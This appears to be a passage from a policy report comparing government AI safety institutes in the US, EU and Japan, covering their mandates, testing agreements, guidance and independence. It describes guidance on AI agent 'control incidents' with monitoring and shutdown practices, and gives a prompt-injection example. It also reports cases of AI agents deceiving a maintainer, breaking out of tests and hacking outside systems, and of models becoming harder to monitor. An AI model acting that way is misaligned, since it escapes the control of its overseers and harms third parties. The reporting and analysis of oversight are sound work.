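In July 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, explained why it tested products, wrote guidance and did fundamental research. She was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she accepts that few government bodies do all three. She thought this was necessary for AI because so much was unknown, including why models produce some of their outputs and which safeguards work best. The institute therefore needed research to write its guidance, and could use test results to decide what to research next. NIST was used to working this way. It has done scientific research for more than a century, and it spent years working with outside experts on its AI risk management framework, a voluntary guide used around the world.

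The lack of regulatory power was deliberate too. Kelly said that existing regulators could already deal with particular uses of AI, such as decisions about loans and jobs. Her institute was to concentrate on the frontier models behind those uses, and she wanted it to be a nimble research body because the models were changing so fast.

Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why the government needed its own testers if companies already wanted safe products to sell. Kelly answered that the stakes were high, and that her institute could bring together what the defence, intelligence, health and energy departments knew about cyber and biological threats. She also said that laboratories, research institutions and non-profits were all publishing different best practices, and that the field needed a "gold standard". NIST is well suited to writing one, but companies adopt a voluntary standard only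 if they find it acceptable, which gives whoever writes it a reason to avoid demanding too much.

### Three names and two missions

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to the institute's first mission. NIST's August 2024 press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, says the institute was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems, with tests and guidelines that would "help accelerate safe AI innovation". Innovation was therefore already part of its mission. Kelly argued that safety makes people trust AI and that people who trust it will adopt it.

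Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute's change of name on 3 June in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, quotes the announcement's complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", although the institute had never regulated anyone.

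| Name | Period | Stated mission |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | From autumn 2026 | The same, with "SI" in place of "AI" |

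The centre's mission changed from reducing a danger in 2023 to serving an industry in 2025, although the 2025 version, reproduced on Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page, mentions "securing" the potential of commercial AI as well as "harnessing" it. The centre's daily work changed less. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks much as before. It also took on reviewing foreign systems for their effects on American interests.

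The centre's latest name stems from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order never mentions the centre, as the full text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. It requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in reports, letters and policy documents. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports.

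For now, "super intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence", because the order borrows the existing legal definition. A federal document about "super intelligence" therefore covers ordinary chatbots. Other offices have treated the new term as a change of wording. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept its programmes running under the new title, and that the Marine Corps told its personnel that rules on security and responsible use would stay the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page also keeps the 2025 mission. However, the centre's new name puts innovation before standards, a change the order didn't call for.

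The order may have larger effects later, because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition of super intelligence. If Congress adopted a definition wider or narrower than the present one of AI, the range of systems the centre is supposed to test could change.

### Testing by agreement

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements with developers, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. It would receive major new models from both companies before and after their release, and study with them how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. NIST said the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Two years later the White House was asking the same companies to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them.

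Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated theirs, which the centre said was to align them with Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan gives the centre the lead in assessments related to national security. Tom's Hardware describes these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, although that leaves out Meta.

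The Commerce Department said in May that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. This is a respectable number for so small a body, but it does not show what the testers found or how many results arrived early enough to influence a release. The centre has published some of its work, and NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The centre therefore needed nobody's permission to test it and put no agreement at risk by reporting on it. A critical report on a model that an American company had shared with the centre would be better evidence of its freedom to publish.

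Anthropic's agreement shows how many pressures can lie behind a voluntary arrangement. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk because it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called the move "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open when the department announced the May agreements. The June export controls added to the pressure, even though the centre itself cannot punish a refusal.

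### The order of June 2026

Until the summer, early access depended on the centre's own agreements. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that created a second process centred on the security agencies. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Under the earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the final version, it asks for about 30 days.

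The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, decides this using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

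Under the order, government testers can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners. News reports usually describe this instead as up to 30 days before release. If a company plans to supply its partners on 1 September and the public on 1 October, testers could start on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would also meet the terms. The order doesn't specify when the period begins for a model that has no partner stage. It also states that none of this may be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

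NIST has a small part in the process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design it, and they must consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director. The order does not include NIST among the bodies that the NSA's director consults about which models are covered. The benchmark deals only with cyber capabilities, whereas the centre had also been testing for biological and chemical risks.

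The order's wording may also explain part of the Mythos 5.1 dispute. Under the order, the American government gets a model first and "other trusted partners" get it afterwards. If officials regarded the British institute as one of those partners, they were applying the June order when they asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make it wait. The order does not mention foreign governments, so this is only a plausible reading. The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was responsible for carrying out the order.

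### What a confidential standard can do

The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported no sign of when the administration would release it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive".

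A standard that the public cannot read can still be useful to the people who have it. Participating companies can work towards the same target, and officials can compare models on the same scale. There are also good reasons for secrecy. A benchmark for cyberattacks may draw on classified knowledge of real weaknesses, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well on them.

These reasons apply to the contents of the tests much more than to the rules around them. In the earlier example of 500 requests for help with a cyberattack, evaluators could keep every request secret and still publish the number of requests, the 5 per cent limit on failures, and the rule that a developer who exceeds it must fix the safeguards and try again. The British institute does something similar when it describes the length and structure of its cyber ranges and reports how often each model succeeds.

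Without seeing the rules, the public learns very little from a statement that a model has been reviewed, because they cannot know what the model had to do or whether it could have failed. A hospital cannot write the standard into a contract, a small developer outside the process cannot follow it, and researchers cannot point out if the threshold is too low.

Secrecy also removes the main pressure that makes voluntary commitments work, which is the risk to a company's reputation if it breaks a public promise. A company that quietly stays out of a confidential process faces no such risk with its customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework. Its Tim Harper told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law on these questions. Publishing the names of participants and the date of each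 review would help, without revealing anything about how to attack a computer.

### Two pieces of public guidance

NIST usually works much more openly. In July 2024 the institute published a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. "Dual-use" means that the same model can serve good and harmful purposes. For example, a model that writes useful software can also write malicious code. The draft set out seven objectives and 21 practices for developers who want to prevent deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks, developing chemical and biological weapons, and creating images of events that never happened.

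Anyone could comment on the draft for 45 days, so that people outside the agency could find mistakes and impractical advice before NIST settled the text. Influence was still unequal, because a large developer can assign staff to write a detailed response and a small charity often can't. Kelly told CSIS that guidance on AI would need frequent revision. NIST gathered evidence for a 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4, through workshops for practitioners and a systematic review of published research.

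The centre's best-known recent guidance, "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", concerns AI agents that go beyond their instructions. NIST, the NSA and CISA published it on 16 October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Frances Green, a lawyer who contributes to a NIST consortium, summarises it in detail in the National Law Review (2026).

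It defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must define the scope of the task or keep humans in charge, and they may be implicit. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Unlike a conventional cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself.

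An event is a control incident in this sense only if the agent's action was "uninstructed". Suppose an agent booking travel for a company finds a web page with a hidden command to transfer money. If the agent obeys, an attacker has instructed it, so the event is not a control incident. If it makes the transfer because it has decided that a bribe would speed up the booking, nobody instructed it, and the event is a control incident. Investigators can often tell these cases apart only by reading the agent's reasoning and the material it saw, which helps to explain why the document puts so much emphasis on keeping records.

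| Stage | Key practice | Examples of recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need; send network traffic through a monitored gateway |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Hold drills; assess the risks before starting a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from logs; attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
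| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep copies of the model and tamper-resistant logs; have people verify key facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Replay the incident to check that new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Warn everyone whose systems the agent compromised |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then report voluntarily to the centre and the NSA |
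| Report | 10. The public | Share information where and when the rules require it |

The British institute's accident of July 2026 would almost certainly count as a control incident. Nobody had told the agent to deceive a software maintainer or forbidden it to do so, but the definition includes implicit limits. The institute's precautions fell short of the first and third practices that the American agencies published almost three months later.

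The practices are voluntary, and the document says that it is not legal guidance. Green, a lawyer, nevertheless expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. She thinks the definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, though no court has tested her prediction. Because the ten practices are published, an insurer can ask a client whether it follows them, which it cannot do with the August framework, even though the NSA and CISA worked on both.

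### Closer to the White House

Guidance and testing both need stable leadership, which the centre has had little of. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, within days after he became director in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent director in early November.

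The White House took a larger part in running the centre. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

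The Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) gave a similar account from different sources. Two unnamed former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change, so it probably happened, but the details are uncertain. If the arrangement is informal, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House only sets priorities or can also stop a report.

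According to the same story, the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped appearing. The October practices show that the centre could still issue guidance, so it was the findings about models that had stopped. No public explanation exists. October's planned move came too late to have caused this, but the co-management that Lutnick reportedly arranged in the spring came early enough that it could have. Another possibility is that the centre's work became part of the confidential framework, which the administration was completing around the time Congress asked.

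Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to leaving model safety to secrecy and executive discretion, which he thought would push aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

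There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The halt in publication is still serious, because it leaves readers without the evidence they would need to check whether anyone has.

Others think that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could use the money. Its allocation was still $10 million a year in November 2026, the same as two years earlier, and even OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more funds and support. A measurement agency also has plenty of work to do. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, pointed out that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. For example, testers who check only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a bad mistake it made while booking it.

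Britain's institute has been both prominent and open. It moved to the centre of government in July 2026 and published some of its most critical findings over the next three months. In the United States, by contrast, publication stopped, and the larger budget had not arrived by the time of the November story.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a new body to coordinate AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

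The announcement followed a voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September. The companies promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role is left for government testing if companies evaluate themselves and hire their own outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can restrict or dismiss an evaluator it has hired, but this argument is weaker while the centre has no right of access, because a company can also decline to give it a model.

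The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force asked the president's science advisers to study risks and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among its leaders, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification but announced no penalty. Developers may therefore end up reporting the same incident to Michael's system, the centre and the NSA.

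The officials above the centre changed again in November. Trump removed Cairncross, who had clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of frontier models, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a *Wall Street Journal* story published by Hindustan Times. Trump has chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* notes that she had suspended a requirement for outside assessments of defence contractors' cybersecurity.

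Clayton, who heads national intelligence and chairs the force, is also acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms the nominee for that post. If the centre's officials still report to the cyber director's office, they now report to him. Democrats, who have complained that the administration defers too much to technology companies, will control Congress from January 2027 and will be able to hold hearings on why the centre stopped publishing.

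## The European Union: an AI Office with legal powers and a code drafted with industry

The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024. It has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. It can demand documents from a developer and access to a model, and a developer that breaks the rules risks a fine. The office is an EU body and a regulator, but it belongs in the comparison because it also assesses advanced models, advises on how to test them, and represents the EU in the international network of institutes.

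### A testing body inside a regulator

The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the act, every reference to the office counts as a reference to the Commission, so the office's powers legally belong to the Commission. The politician in charge is Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The office therefore has no more formal distance from politics than its British or American counterparts.

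The AI Office has more than 140 staff, according to Virkkunen's figures for 2026, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds. That may still be too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the non-profit Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

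Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models, as Britain does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI approached the Commission to offer access, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model moved more slowly over four or five meetings. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported a statement by Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once the AI Office's powers took effect.

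A legal right of access to models is of little use without somewhere to test them. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would not discuss particular models or whether they were available in the EU. Availability matters because the act covers AI used or sold in the EU. That month Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission might have struggled to demand access to it.

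### The powers and the duties behind them

Article 53 of the act requires all companies that provide general-purpose models to document their models, inform the businesses that build on them, and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests, and report serious incidents.

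These duties began in August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Several rounds since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access from the provider | None announced |
| 93 | Require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
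| 101 | Impose fines | None |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

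The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a separate regulation that took effect on 10 August, sets out how providers must give access, how the Commission selects outside experts, and how a company facing a fine can see the file and reply to preliminary findings. These rules are public, whereas Britain's voluntary agreements leave the developer's right of reply unclear.

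The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a "first tool of choice" for the AI Office and says the office will continue them now that it can impose penalties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Such talks are a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but they also give a company regular chances to persuade officials that its current practices are enough, and outsiders cannot hear the argument.

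Other channels make the office less dependent on what developers choose to tell it. Engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge can report anonymously through a secure inbox. A business that builds on another company's model can complain to the Commission about the provider under Article 89. But the complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

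### What the office has done with them

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, so the earlier date is more likely. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

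Two harder cases arose that summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). They also handed over documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

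On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Explaining the request to journalists in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A legal duty to report incidents is little help with those a company hasn't noticed.

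On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings will have to deal with the act's exemption for research. Lawyers told Euronews that the exemption covers testing, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* similarly points to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing their models. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little power over the testing stage,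 when these agents did their damage.

The Commission is also under pressure from Washington. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The office's legal powers protect it from a developer that refuses to cooperate, but the Commission could still decide that a case would do too much diplomatic damage. The repeated requests and the reported plan for proceedings suggest that the Commission has not backed away so far.

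### How experts and companies wrote the code

Article 55 requires a provider to assess systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, provided for in Article 56, describes one way to do it. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out that following this voluntary code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code is still influential because the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to show that they meet their obligations.

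The Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to write the code. They led four working groups, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. The second draft came out in December and the third in March 2025. The Commission aimed to publish the final version in May but published it on 10 July, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

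The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

One change to the text concerned key performance indicators, measurable targets that would help an outsider check whether a company had kept a commitment. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out, strengthened the commitments on reporting instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version. Reporting can reveal more than a crude target does, but it leaves the company to describe its own performance.

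The other provision concerns fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The drafters kept them off the list of systemic risks that every provider must assess. They argued that a model's developer cannot foresee all its uses, so the businesses that apply it should answer for violations. Human rights groups called this a downgrading. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the final version as an attempt at compromise. The fixed list still excludes fundamental rights, but each provider must also draw up its own list of further risks its model could pose, considering factors such as whether a risk grows with the model's capabilities. A provider must therefore look for such risks, but it has considerable discretion over whether they count as systemic.

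Companies had pressed for a lighter text. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Another lobbying document, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, from the German parliament's lobby register, criticised "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The next draft had no performance indicators. The timing is consistent with the companies having got their way but doesn't prove it, because the drafters may have had their own reasons, as they did on fundamental rights. Proving it would require a record of each comment and the drafters' reason for accepting or rejecting it.

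There is better evidence that companies gained something overall. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, said when the code came out that "model providers obtained important concessions". IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that he also said legislators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The final text looks like a compromise in which industry was the strongest influence, or one of the strongest.

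### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of how the code was drafted, based on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. They named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, among others, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The American government had meanwhile sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

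Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a similar charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, saying that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks of the process. Access at that stage is especially valuable because other participants have no later draft in which to object to a change.

In June the campaigners made a further complaint, this time to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. They said that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025), and that the Commission had failed to respond when they raised the matter (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

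The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that independent experts prepared the code in a process open to many stakeholders. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a process can let a thousand people comment and still give a handful of companies far more of the drafters' time. If the Commission thought the companies needed more time with the drafters, it could have said so openly and published a list of its meetings with them.

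### Who may sit on the scientific panel

The EU has much stricter rules for the experts who help it apply the act. The scientific panel advises the AI Office on risks, evaluation methods, and which models count as posing systemic risk. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members in June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

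The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). They combine the three remedies that Thompson describes:

- Prohibition: during their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.
- Disclosure: members must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family, and keep the declaration up to date. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations with members' names and CVs.
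- Management: the Commission takes conflicts into account when it assigns a task, and it can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

The prohibition is narrower than the one in the October 2024 draft, which would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) explains. The final version requires only independence from providers. A practical argument for the change is that a total ban might have left the panel without enough expertise.

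The regulation doesn't automatically exclude from the panel a researcher who left a developer last month and still owns its shares, because she is no longer its employee and may not be under contract to it. She would, however, have to declare the shares. The regulation also doesn't automatically exclude someone who works for a private evaluator that developers pay to test their models, since the contract is with her employer. Zenner (2025) argued in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the panel needs independent evaluators more than anyone, because they have experience of finding a model's dangers from outside the company. In such cases, the panel's independence depends on how strictly officials manage the interests that members declare.

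National quotas narrow the choice further. Each EU country should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU or from associated countries such as Norway. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every very small country could supply a specialist in such a new field. He noted that the Commission may depart from the one-per-country rule when following it would leave gaps in expertise.

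### What an alert can trigger

The panel's main power under Article 90 is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Members can prepare one on their own initiative, but a simple majority (31 of the 60) must approve it. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can request information, evaluate the model, require the provider to reduce the risk, or close the alert without acting.

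The panel can also ask for information about a model if a third of its members agree. The office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Only the members assigned to the task see the answer.

Panel members may not take instructions from anyone, but the panel depends heavily on the Commission, which appoints its chair on the members' recommendation, assigns its tasks and provides its secretariat. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The rules protect the panel from developers better than from the Commission, which it advises. If the Commission wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government, the panel could still issue an alert but could not make the AI Office act on it.

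According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Neither the meeting nor the requests for information sent that autumn is evidence that the panel has issued an alert.

### Separating experts from interested parties

Industry has seats on the Advisory Forum, whose 174 members come from business, civil society and universities, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). In November the forum elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial ones. This is clearer than putting everybody on one committee, because readers of the forum's advice know that some of its members speak for companies.

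The drafting of the code also formally separated the two roles, with independent experts writing and companies commenting. In practice, some commenters reportedly had much better access to the writers than others, which is what the complaints are about. A rule like the panel's can't prevent that, because a declaration of interests lists whom an expert works for, not which companies she met recently or what they asked her to change.

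The order of events also favoured the companies. The Commission published the code almost eleven months before it appointed the panel, so developers could influence the commitments before the EU had a standing body of independent experts to examine them. The panel can still advise the office to test more strictly than the code suggests, but it would be arguing against a text that the Commission has accepted as adequate and most of the leading developers have signed.

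## Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia: six different mandates

The six institutes in this section mostly write guidance, support research or help companies instead of reporting on particular models. They are smaller than Britain's institute, and few governments have a law like the EU's.

*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's April 2026 draft plan for strengthening Japan's institute, sorted the world's institutes into three types. In Britain and the United States, the government tests models itself. The EU relies on law. Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open-source tools and their research communities to produce guidance that companies can apply. The Cabinet Office wanted Japan to take the best of all three. Its scheme is rough, because South Korea has also had a binding AI law since January 2026.

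### Japan: guides first, tests later

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, ordered the creation of Japan's AI Safety Institute in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024. The institute has no statute of its own. Its office is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and the Cabinet Office and twelve other ministries and agencies oversee it. Its tasks are to study how to evaluate AI, draft criteria and work with its counterparts abroad.

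The institute is small for so many tasks. In its *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), it reported about 30 full-time and part-time staff, compared with about 200 in Britain. It also complained that public-sector pay limits make recruitment hard and that the number of organisations involved makes it slow to react.

Japan's Cabinet Office found that the country's AI safety institute lacked the staff and facilities to build its own evaluation tools or test models, and that it did not look for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. As a result, the institute itself produced only guides for companies. Other organizations did some of the other work that carried its name. For example, the institute hired NEC, a technology company that sells its own AI systems, and other contractors to build a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output.

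This is very probably the open-source evaluation tool that the institute released in September 2025, although the institute's annual report describes the tool without mentioning a contractor. Anyone can inspect the code, so NEC would have had trouble hiding a bias in its own favour. But people who use a government test should be able to find out easily that a company in the same market helped to write it.

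The Japan AI Safety Institute's two main guides are partly for businesses that offer services built on other companies' models. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) sets out what to check, when and by whom. It lists ten perspectives: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. A bank might check the robustness of its customer chatbot, for instance, by rewording the same question twenty times and comparing the answers.

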